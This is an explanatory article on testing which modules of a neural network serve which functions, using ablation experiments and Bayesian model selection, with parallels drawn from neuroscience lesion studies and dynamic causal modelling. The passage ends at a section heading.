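# Comparing causal wiring hypotheses for modules in neural networks by model selection

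## Modules, functions and the rival wirings

A wiring hypothesis is a claim about which parts of a neural network carry out which functions, and which parts influence which others. For example, a language model may be able to copy names from earlier in a text and to complete dates. One part of the network could be responsible for both abilities, each ability could have its own part, or two parts could substitute for each other. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour, test such hypotheses mostly by disabling or altering parts of the network. Using the results to choose between hypotheses is a problem of model selection, the branch of statistics that compares rival explanations of the same data.

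### Components, modules and functions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. The constants in those operations are its weights, which training adjusts until the outputs suit the purpose. A forward pass is one run of the network on one input. During the pass, each part produces numbers, called its activations, that feed into later parts. A component is any part that a researcher can record or alter by itself, such as a single neuron, whose activation is one number, or a whole layer. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, a component can also be an attention head, which carries information from one position in a text to another. Researchers often experiment on GPT-2 small, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, because it has only twelve layers and 144 attention heads.

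A module is a group of components that a hypothesis treats as one unit. The researcher chooses the grouping. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in their review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers, since single neurons and heads tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Any two functions share a module if the grouping is coarse enough, because the whole network can be treated as one module, but a finer grouping may separate them. A finding that two functions share a module therefore holds only for the grouping that produced it.

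A module's function is its contribution to a task, measured by how much the network's output on the task depends on the module. A task here is a set of inputs with a score. A common example in the literature is indirect object identification, in which the network should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The score can be the share of correct answers or the logit difference, which is the raw score (logit) the network computes for "Mary" minus the one for "John".

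This notion of function is thin and easily misleads, as Jonas and Kording (2017) showed in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They removed transistors one at a time from a processor that runs video games and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of 1,560 stopped every game, and some removals stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. The transistors in this last group implement simple operations such as addition, which one game happens to need at a point where another does not. A module on which task X depends may likewise perform a general operation that is not specific to X.

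Researchers describe the forward pass as a causal graph, in which each component is a node and an arrow runs from one component to another if the first component's output feeds into the second's input. An intervention sets a node to a chosen value and lets the rest of the forward pass run as usual, so any downstream change is caused by that node. Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's normal contribution, for instance by replacing its activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. The choice of replacement can affect the result.

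### What the weights leave open

The question remains even though researchers have every weight of the network and can compute any activation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, accept that this is a complete description of the computation, but observe that it doesn't let anyone say how the network tells a cat from a dog. They doubt that a network trained on a complex task must have a compact description, and recommend studying the learning rules instead. A wiring hypothesis has to explain much less than a compact description of the whole network would, which is one reason to think the question can be answered.

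A network's causal graph shows only which components could influence which others. In a transformer, nearly every component could influence nearly every later one, because each head and each neuron adds its output to a shared running total, the residual stream, from which all later components take their input. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tried to narrow down these possible connections using the weights alone. For each pair of components, Wang computed a coefficient between 0 and 1 that compares the directions in which one component adds to the stream with the directions to which the other is sensitive. In GPT-2 small, 47% of head pairs were coupled significantly more strongly than random orientation would produce. A stricter test, which kept only pairs that stand out even among trained pairs of the same kind, left 1,051 of 28,512 possible head-to-head connections.

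That graph is far more usable. By Wang's own description, though, it still shows the connections that the weights permit rather than the information that passes through them on a given body of text. To learn what one cluster of heads did, Wang had to ablate it.

Biologists have met a related problem in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose wiring diagram they know neuron by neuron. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and recorded the responses of the others. Of 23,433 pairs, 1,310 (6%) met their strict criterion for a functional connection, and a large fraction of the pairs with a direct wired connection counted as functionally unconnected. The parallel with artificial networks is only partial, because the worm's diagram often leaves out the strength and sign of a connection, as well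 as signals that travel outside the synapses, while an artificial network's weights have no such gaps. But the weights don't include the input, and which arrows matter for a function depends on the activations that the task produces.

### Five wirings for two modules

In this example, a network has two modules, A and B, and performs two tasks, X and Y. An experimenter measures the network's score on each task before and after ablating a module. The drop is the percentage of the original above-chance score that is lost after the ablation. Five hypotheses cover the simplest possible wirings.

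Under the shared hypothesis, A serves both X and Y, and B serves neither. Under the split hypothesis, A serves X and B serves Y. Under the redundant hypothesis, either module alone suffices for both tasks. Under the additive hypothesis, each module supplies part of the score on both tasks, illustrated here with shares of 60% for A and 40% for B. Under the serial hypothesis, A feeds B and affects the output only through B. The table gives the drop each hypothesis predicts, assuming that no third part of the network can perform X or Y.

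| Hypothesis | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | X 100, Y 100 | X 0, Y 0 | X 100, Y 100 |
| Split | X 100, Y 0 | X 0, Y 100 | X 100, Y 100 |
| Redundant | X 0, Y 0 | X 0, Y 0 | X 100, Y 100 |
| Additive | X 60, Y 60 | X 40, Y 40 | X 100, Y 100 |
| Serial | X 100, Y 100 | X 100, Y 100 | X 100, Y 100 |

Several of the hypotheses predict the same results when the experiment is incomplete. If the experimenter ablates only A, shared and serial both predict total loss. If the experimenter ablates only B, shared and redundant both predict that nothing happens. If the experimenter measures only task X, none of the three ablations can distinguish shared from split, because the two hypotheses differ only in what happens to Y.

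The table omits the null hypothesis that neither module has anything to do with X or Y. The last column is useful for testing it, even though that column is the same in every row. When the experimenter ablates one module at a time, the null hypothesis predicts the same results as the redundant row, where either module is enough. Only ablating both together can distinguish the two hypotheses.

The column also yields a simple index of how the modules combine. Write *d*(A), *d*(B) and *d*(AB) for the drops on one task after ablating A, B and both. The interaction is

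*I* = *d*(AB) − *d*(A) − *d*(B).

*I* is zero for the additive row. It is +100 for the redundant row, because the joint loss far exceeds the sum of the separate losses, and −100 for the serial row, because the second ablation causes no further loss. The shared and split rows also give zero, but the separate drops on the two tasks distinguish them.

Even the full table cannot establish the direction of influence. The serial row would be the same if B fed A instead, or if A and B worked in parallel and the output needed both. To determine the direction, the experimenter has to ablate A and record B's activation as well as the final score. B's activation changes if A feeds B, but not if the two work in parallel.

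The choice of score also affects whether two modules look additive or redundant. Suppose that A adds 3 to the logit difference on every prompt of a two-way choice and B adds 2. Ablating A leaves a difference of 2, ablating B leaves 3, and ablating both leaves 0, so the drops are 60, 40 and 100 percent, which match the additive row. If the score is instead the share of correct answers, neither single ablation lowers it, because the network answers correctly whenever the difference is above zero. Ablating both reduces the network to guessing. The same network and interventions now match the redundant row, so a claim that two modules are redundant needs to include the score used.

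These differences matter in practice when a developer wants to remove ability X but keep ability Y. If the wiring is split, ablating A removes only X. If it is shared, ablating A removes both abilities, and if it is redundant, ablating A leaves X intact. The wiring also matters for monitoring, which Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's goals, along with modifying a network's mechanisms and predicting how it will act in unfamiliar situations. A monitor that records only A will miss whatever B can do in A's place.

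Redundancy can also help when one task needs a connection that another task needs removed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the conflict disappears if the connection has a substitute on the first task. The module with the largest effect under ablation is not necessarily the one to edit. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) cites earlier work in which the locations that causal experiments identified were not the best places to change the weights.

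### What single ablations miss

Mueller illustrates the problem of redundancy with a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. It would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so someone who tests the throws by removing one at a time will conclude that neither rock broke the bottle. An experimenter who ablates one component at a time is applying the same test, and will overlook every component that has a substitute.

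Single ablations often have little or no effect. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) found that masking one attention head at a time in a translation model and in the language model BERT usually left the score close to the original, and sometimes raised it. In the first encoder layer of the translation model, the most damaging removal lowered BLEU, a standard score for translations, by 0.53 points, while one removal in the third layer raised it by 0.24. These results don't show whether the heads that made no difference are idle or redundant.

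Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a clear case of substitution in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which traced how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification. When they ablated all the "Name Mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They labelled the eight heads with the strongest direct effect after the ablation "Backup Name Movers", though only four of these had closely resembled Name Movers beforehand. They conjectured that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so favours networks that still work when parts are missing.

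The two-module table assumes that no third part can perform the task, and that assumption fails in this case. An experimenter who had taken A and B to be two of the original Name Movers would have found little loss even after ablating both, and might have concluded that they were irrelevant. Testing every combination of heads is not feasible, because the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Experimenters therefore need some prior idea of which heads belong together to narrow the search, and a wiring hypothesis is one source of such an idea.

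Mueller distinguishes this kind of backup from the case of the two simultaneous rocks. A backup head contributes little until the main head is gone, so a researcher who has found the main head can ablate it and look for what appears. Two components that are always active and each sufficient alone give no such starting point. In 2024, Mueller thought that nobody had yet shown this simultaneous form in a large language model, and that when several components push the output the same way, their effects will more often add up. If so, single ablations find most contributors, and the case in the redundant row is rarer than the worry about it suggests.

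Chen and colleagues have since tested the three patterns directly in GPT-2 small, at the level of connections rather than modules. Connections into a component form what they call an OR gate if any one of them suffices, an ADDER gate if their effects sum, and an AND gate if the component needs them all. Under ablation, an AND gate looks the same as the serial row. For each receiving component, they removed one or two connections at random, thirty times, and measured how much the network's output probabilities changed. Removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one at AND gates, and a markedly larger effect at ADDER gates. At OR gates, removing one had very little effect.

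They had already sorted the connections into the three types using other interventions, so the experiment checks the sorting and does not measure how common each type is in the network. The proportions varied with the search method. Still, the OR connections almost always came from components with the same role in the task, while AND connections usually joined components with different roles, as one would expect if the OR connections were substitutes.

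Redundancy and addition are harder to tell apart when many components are involved, as in Wang's ablation of a cluster of thirty heads. The task was to copy a random sequence of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) on its second appearance in the prompt. The cluster contained all five induction heads, which specialise in repeating whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Ablating those five destroyed 60.8% of the network's copying ability, and ablating all thirty destroyed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of the same size, matched layer by layer. Wang concludes that the other 25 heads, each nearly inert by itself, carry redundant machinery. But the two totals would be the same if there were no redundancy and each of the 25 heads added about 1.4 percentage points. Ablating the 25 together while leaving the five induction heads intact would help to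 separate these explanations. A loss of about 34% would favour addition, and a much smaller loss would mean that the five can compensate for losing the rest.

### The same question about brain regions

Neuroscientists' oldest method for finding out which part of the brain does what is also ablation, though the lesions came from disease, injury or surgery. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) traces the method from the nineteenth-century work of Broca and Wernicke to the patient H.M., who could no longer form new memories after surgeons removed tissue that included most of his hippocampus. Neuroscientists once hoped that lesions would identify the regions necessary for a task and that brain imaging would identify the regions sufficient for it.

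Two observations complicated that plan, and both have counterparts in the table. First, one region can take part in many functions. The hippocampus, for example, has functions including episodic memory, spatial navigation and creative thinking. Second, different systems can produce the same behaviour, so for some functions no single region may be both necessary and sufficient. *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* (2021) gives the example of a reader who can pronounce a familiar regular word either by recognising it whole or by applying spelling rules, and who may fall back on the rules if recognition fails. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy, and some reserve "redundancy" for inefficiency. In *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020), being able to lift a cup with either hand is degenerate, while using both hands is redundant. Interpretability researchers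 generally say "redundant" where a neuroscientist would say "degenerate".

Neuroscientists developed dynamic causal modelling to compare hypotheses about how brain regions influence one another. It fits equations for the interacting regions to recordings and ranks the candidate wirings by a statistical measure of evidence. The two-module example needs a similar method, because measured drops are rarely exactly 0 or 100 and the additive hypothesis can fit almost any of them. It reproduces the shared row with shares of 100% and 0%, and the split row with different shares for each task. If the experimenter chose the hypothesis with the closest fit, shared and split could never beat additive, even in a network where one of them was true. Bayesian model selection addresses this by averaging each hypothesis's fit over all the shares it allows, which lowers the score of a flexible hypothesis when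 many of those shares fit the data poorly.

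## How Bayesian model selection scores hypotheses

Bayesian model selection ranks hypotheses by how probable each one made the results before they were observed. To use it, a researcher first turns each wiring hypothesis into a statistical model that assigns a probability to every possible result of the experiment. For example, the hypothesis that B alone serves task Y becomes a model in which ablating A changes the score on Y only by noise, while ablating B changes it by noise plus an effect of unknown size.

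### Likelihood, prior and model evidence

The unknown quantities in a model are its parameters, written *θ*. The model above has one, the size of B's effect. The likelihood, p(*D* | *θ*, *H*), is the probability of the data *D* under hypothesis *H* if the parameters have the value *θ*. The prior, p(*θ* | *H*), states how plausible each value is before the experiment. Model evidence, which statisticians also call the marginal likelihood, is the average of the likelihood over the prior:

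p(*D* | *H*) = ∫ p(*D* | *θ*, *H*) p(*θ* | *H*) d*θ*

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two hypotheses' evidences. Researchers often report its natural logarithm, because the log Bayes factors of independent measurements add up. A value of 0 favours neither hypothesis, and a value of 3 favours the first by about 20 to 1, which by convention counts as strong evidence, according to Jafarian, Zeidman and colleagues (2019), in *Structure Learning in Coupled Dynamical Systems and Dynamic Causal Modelling*. The posterior probability of a hypothesis also depends on p(*H*), its own probability before the experiment, which is separate from the prior over its parameters:

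p(*H*ᵢ | *D*) = p(*D* | *H*ᵢ) p(*H*ᵢ) / Σⱼ p(*D* | *H*ⱼ) p(*H*ⱼ)

Evidence penalises a hypothesis that spreads its predictions widely, because the probabilities it gives to all possible results must sum to 1. A hypothesis compatible with almost any drop can give only a little probability to each. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, illustrate this with the irregularities in Mercury's orbit. Early in the twentieth century, the favoured explanations were an undiscovered planet, orbital debris or a change to Newton's law of gravity. General relativity also fits the observed orbit but could not have explained other possible orbits, so its evidence is much higher than that of the alternatives.

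For a model with one parameter, the evidence is roughly the likelihood at the best-fitting value multiplied by the ratio of the posterior's width to the prior's width. Statisticians call this ratio the Occam factor. It shrinks when the data rule out most of the values that the prior allowed. A parameter that the data don't constrain adds no penalty, so the penalty doesn't depend only on the number of parameters.

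### Two ablations on task Y

Suppose an experimenter measures the logit difference on task Y, and it drops by 0.5 after ablating A and by 3 after ablating B, with one trial each. The noise has a standard deviation *σ* of 1 and represents variation between prompts, since the network always gives the same output for a given prompt. If a module has an effect, the prior for its size is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *τ* = 2. This prior allows negative drops because some ablations improve the score.

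For a module with *n* trials and drops that sum to *S*, the log Bayes factor for "this module has an effect" against "it has none" is

ln BF = ½ · *τ*²*S*² / (*σ*²(*σ*² + *τ*²*n*)) − ½ · ln(1 + *τ*²*n*/*σ*²).

The first term is the gain in fit from allowing an effect. The second is the penalty, which depends on the number of trials but not on their results. For B, the gain is ½ × 4 × 9 / 5 = 3.60 and the penalty is ½ ln 5 = 0.80, so the log Bayes factor is 2.80. For A, the gain is 0.10 and the penalty is the same, so the log Bayes factor is −0.70. The two ablations are independent measurements, so the log Bayes factor for "both have an effect" is the sum, 2.09. The table shows the posteriors if the three hypotheses have equal priors.

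| Hypothesis for task Y | Gain in fit | Penalty | ln BF against no effect | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only (as in split) | 3.60 | 0.80 | 2.80 | 66% |
| A only (as in shared) | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.70 | 2% |
| Both (as in additive or serial) | 3.70 | 1.61 | 2.09 | 32% |

"Both" has the closest fit, but the evidence favours "B only". Allowing A an effect adds 0.10 to the log evidence by improving the fit, but subtracts 0.80 through the Occam factor. This factor is 0.45 (logarithm −0.80) because the trial narrows the standard deviation of A's effect from 2 to 0.89. The preference for "B only" is only about two to one, so a single trial doesn't settle whether A contributes to Y.

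More trials would settle whether A has an effect. If A's drop still averaged 0.5 after 100 trials, the log Bayes factor would rise from −0.70 to 9.5, which is overwhelming support for a small effect. If the drop averaged zero, the log Bayes factor would fall only to −3.0. Support for a real effect grows in proportion to the number of trials, while support for no effect grows with the logarithm of that number. An experimenter therefore needs many more trials to show that A plays no part than to show that B plays a large one.

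These posteriors also depend on which hypotheses are on the list. Adding a fourth hypothesis, that neither module has an effect, changes the first three posteriors only slightly, to 63%, 2% and 31%, and the fourth hypothesis gets 4%. The posteriors sum to 100% even if the list omits the true wiring.

### The width of the prior

The choice of *τ* = 2 affects the result. The next table repeats the calculation with the same two drops and other widths.

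| Prior s.d. *τ* | B only | A only | Both | ln BF, B only against no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 18% | 39% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 66% | 2% | 32% | 2.80 |
| 10 | 89% | 1% | 10% | 2.15 |
| 100 | 98% | 1% | 1% | −0.11 |

"B only" comes first in every row, but its lead over "both" grows from about 1.1:1 to about 88:1. With the widest prior, the data slightly favour "no effect" over an effect of B, although B's drop is three times the standard deviation of the noise. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. It happens because the prior puts nearly all its probability on effects far larger than 3, and the observed effect was not that large.

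Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, show the same problem with more data. They generated 100 points from a straight line plus noise and compared a constant, a straight line and a quadratic curve. With prior variances of 0.1 and 1 on the coefficients, the straight line had the highest evidence. With a variance of 10,000, the log evidence was −158.82 for the constant and −160.81 for the straight line, so the evidence favored the constant, the wrong model, by about 7 to 1.

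Lotfi and colleagues do not regard this sensitivity as a flaw, because evidence is meant to score the prior along with the rest of the hypothesis. This is reasonable for wirings if the prior reflects what the researcher actually expects. In a network whose intact logit difference is about 5, a prior with a standard deviation of 100 implies that effects are usually much larger than 5, which is a strange assumption rather than a cautious one. A researcher can base the width on ablations of other modules in the same network, and should check whether the ranking stays the same when the width changes.

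### Approximations to the evidence

In the example, the integral has an exact formula because the drops depend linearly on the effects and every distribution is normal. For most models, the integral has no exact formula, so researchers use one of several approximations.

The Laplace approximation finds the most probable parameter values and fits a normal distribution to the posterior there, using the curvature at the peak to set its width. It is exact in the ablation example. In general, it assumes that nearly all the probability lies around one roughly normal peak. Lotfi and colleagues show how it fails when there are many peaks. Their toy model predicts data from sin(*w*), so equally good values of *w* recur every 2*π*. As they widened the prior on *w*, the true evidence stayed roughly constant because the wider prior included more good values. The Laplace estimate kept falling because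 it counted only one peak.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a simpler approximation that estimates the log evidence as the log likelihood at the best fit minus (*d*/2) ln *n*, for *d* parameters and *n* observations. It assumes a large sample and a single peak in the likelihood, and it ignores the prior. In the ablation example, with 100 trials per module, the exact penalty for one effect is 3.00 and the BIC penalty is 2.30. The 0.69 difference comes from the width of the prior, and collecting more trials does not remove it.

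Sources disagree about whether BIC is too lenient or too strict. Lotfi and colleagues report that it tends to prefer models with too few constraints. Penny, Stephan and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Families of Dynamic Causal Models*, found the opposite when they reanalysed a study of how brain regions process speech. The original study had scored each wiring with the stricter of BIC and a similar criterion, AIC, and its ten best wirings averaged 2.4 connections that changed with the type of speech. With a closer approximation, the ten best averaged 4.5. Both findings make sense because BIC penalises every parameter equally. The penalty is too small if the prior is wide compared with the noise, as in the ablation example, and too large if the data hardly move a parameter from its prior.

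The closer approximation was variational free energy, the standard score in dynamic causal modelling. It replaces the true posterior with a simpler distribution *q*, usually a normal one, and adjusts *q* to maximise

*F* = E_*q*[ln p(*D* | *θ*, *H*)] − KL(*q* ‖ prior).

The first term, accuracy, is the average log likelihood under *q*. The second, complexity, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *q* from the prior, which measures how different the two distributions are and is zero if they are identical. *F* is lower than the log evidence by the divergence of *q* from the true posterior. A researcher who treats the difference between two free energies as a log Bayes factor therefore assumes that this gap is small, or about equal, for both hypotheses. That assumption can fail if only one of the hypotheses has a posterior with several peaks.

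Random sampling can estimate the evidence without assuming a shape for the posterior. The simplest version draws parameter values from the prior and averages their likelihoods, but with many parameters almost no draw fits the data, and the estimate becomes useless. Some models can be simulated even though their likelihood is unavailable. For these, *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (Chatha, Bu and Zelner, 2026) describes a method that trains a neural network on simulated datasets to estimate how probable any dataset is under the model. The paper uses this method to compare theories of reinfection in a historic influenza epidemic. The same method could estimate the evidence for a wiring hypothesis written as a simulator, though it may work poorly on data with very many dimensions.

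Chatha and colleagues also use the estimate to check whether a hypothesis is plausible, which a ranking can't show. They simulate data from the hypothesis and calculate how often the simulated data are less probable under it than the real data. In the ablation example, the figure is 36% for "B only" and 1% for "A only", so a researcher could reject "A only" even if it were the only candidate.

### When the data cannot single out the parameters

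BIC and the Laplace approximation both need a likelihood with a proper peak, which is missing when different parameter values give identical predictions. Suppose that under the serial hypothesis, *a* is the strength of A's influence on B and *b* is the strength of B's influence on the output. An experimenter who ablates A and measures only the score learns only the product *ab*. Every pair with the same product fits equally well, so the likelihood has a ridge instead of a peak. BIC subtracts ln *n* for the two parameters, but the log evidence falls by only about half that. BIC would therefore favor a simpler hypothesis over the serial one more often than it should. Recording B's activation as well would help, because it measures *a* directly.

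Statisticians call such models singular. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, measured the error in a model that mixes two normal distributions and has the two means and the mixing proportion as its three parameters. When the data came from two distinct distributions, the log evidence fell by 1.49 relative to the true distribution's log likelihood for each unit increase in ln *n*, close to the 1.5 that BIC predicts. When the data came from a single normal distribution, it fell by only 0.81. The model can match a single normal distribution either with equal means, so that the mixing proportion has no effect, or with zero weight on one component, so that its mean has no effect.

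Sumio Watanabe worked out the correct penalty for large samples. Its main term is *λ* ln *n*, where *λ*, the learning coefficient, replaces *d*/2. In Drton and Plummer's example with a single normal distribution, *λ* is 0.75, not 1.5. But *λ* depends on the true distribution, which the researcher is trying to find. Drton and Plummer therefore average the approximations for the different possible truths, with weights that depend on the data. The theory also assumes independent observations from the same distribution, as *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes. Repeated ablations on closely related prompts may violate that assumption.

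Neural networks are singular models, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) calls the usual derivation of BIC a "serious mathematical error" when applied to them. This objection concerns the network's weights, which are not the parameters of a wiring hypothesis. The hypothesis "B only" has one parameter, and ablating B determines it, however many weights the network has. Whether BIC suits a wiring hypothesis depends on whether the experiment can measure every effect that the hypothesis includes.

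### Cross-validation

Outside Bayesian statistics, researchers usually compare models by cross-validation. They fit each model to part of the data, score its predictions for the rest, and repeat with other splits. Cross-validation is closely related to the evidence, which equals the probability of the first observation, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Fong and Holmes proved that if the score is the log of the predicted probability, the log evidence is the sum of the cross-validation scores for every number of held-out observations, from one to all of them.

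The sum includes predictions that a model makes with little or no training data, and these depend heavily on the prior. Fong and Holmes calculate that 10% of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. They suggest leaving out the early terms. In their example with the very wide prior, the straight line ranked first again when the models were trained on at least 10% of the data before scoring.

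With plenty of data, ordinary cross-validation gives little reason to reject an unnecessary arrow, because the fit estimates the arrow at close to zero and it hardly harms the predictions. Fong and Holmes cite an earlier proof that holding out one observation at a time does not reliably find the true model in a linear problem, even with unlimited data. Lotfi and colleagues consider Bayesian evidence suitable for comparing fixed hypotheses, but a poor guide to which trained model will predict new data best. A researcher who wants to know whether an arrow exists therefore has reason to prefer evidence, provided the prior is defensible. If the aim is only to predict the effect of further ablations, cross-validation is a more direct measure of how well a hypothesis does so.

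### Families of hypotheses and averages over them

The number of possible wirings grows quickly with the number of modules, and the best one may score only slightly higher than many others. Penny and colleagues therefore group hypotheses into families that share the feature of interest. A family's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities.

When families of hypotheses differ in size, their priors need a correction. In the ablation example, two of the three hypotheses, "A only" and "both", give A an effect on Y. If all three start with equal probability, the claim that A affects Y has a prior of two thirds just because two hypotheses include it. Its posterior is 34%. Penny and colleagues instead give each family the same prior and divide it equally among the family's members. "B only" then starts at one half and the other two at one quarter each, and the posterior probability that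 A affects Y falls to 21%.

They applied the method to recordings of three brain regions while people listened to normal or time-reversed speech. The candidates combined seven options for which regions receive the sound directly with 64 options for which connections change when the speech is intelligible, giving 448 wirings. If all participants are assumed to have the same wiring, the family in which sound enters only through the posterior temporal region had a posterior probability of 1.00 to two decimal places. Within that family, 16 wirings were too close to separate, so the data did not identify a single complete wiring.

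The answer was less certain when Penny and colleagues allowed the wiring to differ between people. They estimated that 44% of the population had that input, against 27% for the anterior temporal region. In this kind of analysis, the choice of candidates can reverse the ranking. Suppose wiring 1 scores best for 7 people and wiring 2 for 10. If the researcher adds a wiring 3 that closely resembles wiring 2, and it scores best for 4 of those 10, wiring 1 moves into first place with 7 people, against 6 for wiring 2 and 4 for wiring 3. Grouping wirings 2 and 3 into a family prevents this. The same problem could arise with networks trained from different random starting points (seeds) if they solve a task in different ways.

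Averaging over models gives an estimate of an effect without first choosing one model. In the ablation example, the estimated effect of A is 0.4 under the two hypotheses in which A matters, slightly below the measured 0.5 because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. Under "B only", the effect is zero. Weighting these estimates by the original posteriors gives an average of 0.14 for A. The average for B is 2.35. A developer can use these averages to predict how much damage an ablation will do, even before choosing between "B only" and "both". In the speech study, the average over the family showed that intelligible speech strengthened only the connections from the posterior temporal region to the other two regions.

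### Uses in interpretability

*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) used model evidence to compare probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy is hard to interpret, because a flexible probe can do well by memorising its training data, and some studies found that random vectors scored as well as the activations of trained networks. Immer and colleagues treated each combination of a representation and a probe as one model of the labels. For each representation, they selected the probe with the highest evidence from a set of linear classifiers and small neural networks, then used that evidence to compare the representations.

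Across 28 tasks, random vectors never scored higher than pretrained representations. Linear probes, which many researchers choose for their simplicity, rarely scored highest on tasks about single words or grammatical relations between words. fastText, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence, had higher evidence than BERT for verb tense and for all the Turkish word-level tasks. On two of the sentence-level tasks, no representation had much higher evidence than random vectors. All these scores rely on the Laplace approximation, so they are less reliable when the chosen probe is a neural network.

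This is model selection on a network's activations, but it doesn't compare wirings. A probe can find information that the network never uses. If A's activations had higher evidence than B's as a source of the labels for task Y, the information would be easier to read from A, but the output on Y might not depend on A.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, come closer to a Bayesian treatment of wirings. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. Besides testing findings against randomised networks, they propose treating an explanation of a network as a surrogate model, a simpler model that predicts how the network behaves, including under intervention. A researcher would place a prior π(*e*) over the candidate explanations *e*, perhaps one that favours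 sparse or modular ones. A likelihood P(*T* | *e*) would state how probable the recorded traces *T* are under each explanation. Traces are activations and outputs, with or without interventions. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

π(*e* | *T*) ∝ P(*T* | *e*) π(*e*)

The ablation example is a small case of this, in which the traces are the two recorded drops and there are three explanations. Méloux and colleagues expect the posterior to remain spread over several explanations whenever the traces cannot distinguish them. For example, single ablations cannot distinguish the redundant wiring from the null hypothesis. The Bayes factor between the two is exactly 1, so the ratio of their probabilities would stay equal to their prior ratio even after a thousand more single ablations.

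Méloux and colleagues also suggest using the posterior to choose the next experiment, by selecting the intervention that should reduce the uncertainty most. To distinguish the redundant wiring from the null hypothesis, that intervention is ablating A and B together. They propose the Bayesian version as future work and do not apply it to a network. The hardest part will probably be defining the likelihood. A single normal distribution was enough in the ablation example, but a likelihood for full traces would have to cover thousands of activations that depend on one another.

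## Dynamic causal modelling of brain data

Karl Friston and colleagues introduced dynamic causal modelling (DCM) in 2003 for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through its effect on blood oxygen. A researcher writes each candidate wiring as differential equations that predict the recording. These equations give the likelihood needed to compare the candidates by model evidence.

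Dynamic causal modelling aims to estimate effective connectivity, the directed influence of one brain region on another. *A guide to group effective connectivity analysis, part 1* (Zeidman, Jafarian and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this from structural connectivity (the physical tracts between regions) and functional connectivity (statistical dependence, such as correlation). Neither is enough to establish an influence, because two regions can correlate when a third drives both, and a tract may have no measurable effect, like many of the roundworm's wired connections.

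### Regions, inputs and the state equation

The guide works through an experiment on how the left and right frontal lobes interact when people process meaning. Participants saw words or pictures and judged either their meaning or their appearance. A conventional analysis, which tests each point of the brain separately, had found four frontal regions that responded to the task, one upper (dorsal) and one lower (ventral) in each hemisphere. The researchers summarised each region as a single time series with one value every 3.6 seconds. DCM estimates influences only among the regions included in the model, so every later step depends on the choice of regions.

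The researcher also needs a record of the experimental conditions over time, the inputs *u*. An input might be 1 while a word is on the screen and 0 otherwise. The standard equation for neural activity is

d*x*/d*t* = (*A* + Σⱼ *u*ⱼ*B*ⱼ)*x* + *Cu*

where *x* lists the activity of the regions, with one number for each. *A*, *B* and *C* are tables of numbers (matrices), not the modules A and B of the earlier examples. *A* contains the baseline connections. Its entry in row 2, column 1 is the influence of region 1 on region 2, which is positive if region 1 excites region 2 and negative if it inhibits it. Each input *j* has its own matrix *B*ⱼ, which gives the change in every connection while that input is on. *C* gives the strength with which each input drives each region directly.

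The entries are rates in hertz. Each region also inhibits itself, by default at −0.5 Hz, so its activity dies away after an input ends. The software estimates a multiplier for this rate and keeps the result negative, because a region that excited itself could make the predicted activity grow without limit.

A small example shows why the difference between *B* and *C* matters. Suppose a visual stimulus drives region 1 with a strength of 0.5, region 1 excites region 2 with a strength of 0.2, and both regions inhibit themselves at 0.5. While the stimulus is on, region 1 settles at 0.5/0.5 = 1 and region 2 at 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. When participants pay attention to the stimulus, region 2 rises to 0.6. At least three wirings explain this:

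- Attention strengthens the connection from region 1 to region 2 by 0.1, which is an entry in *B*.
- Attention drives region 2 directly with a strength of 0.1, which is an entry in *C*.
- Attention weakens region 2's self-inhibition from 0.5 to 0.33, which is an entry on the diagonal of *B*.

If participants also pay attention while no stimulus is present, region 2 rises to 0.2 under direct driving but stays inactive under the other two wirings. This is one reason Zeidman and colleagues recommend varying the stimulus and the context independently. In this example, only timing can distinguish a stronger connection from weaker self-inhibition. Region 2 approaches its new level with a time constant of 2 seconds if the connection is stronger and 3 seconds if self-inhibition is weaker, which is a small difference to detect with a scan every 3.6 seconds.

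### Wirings as patterns of zeros

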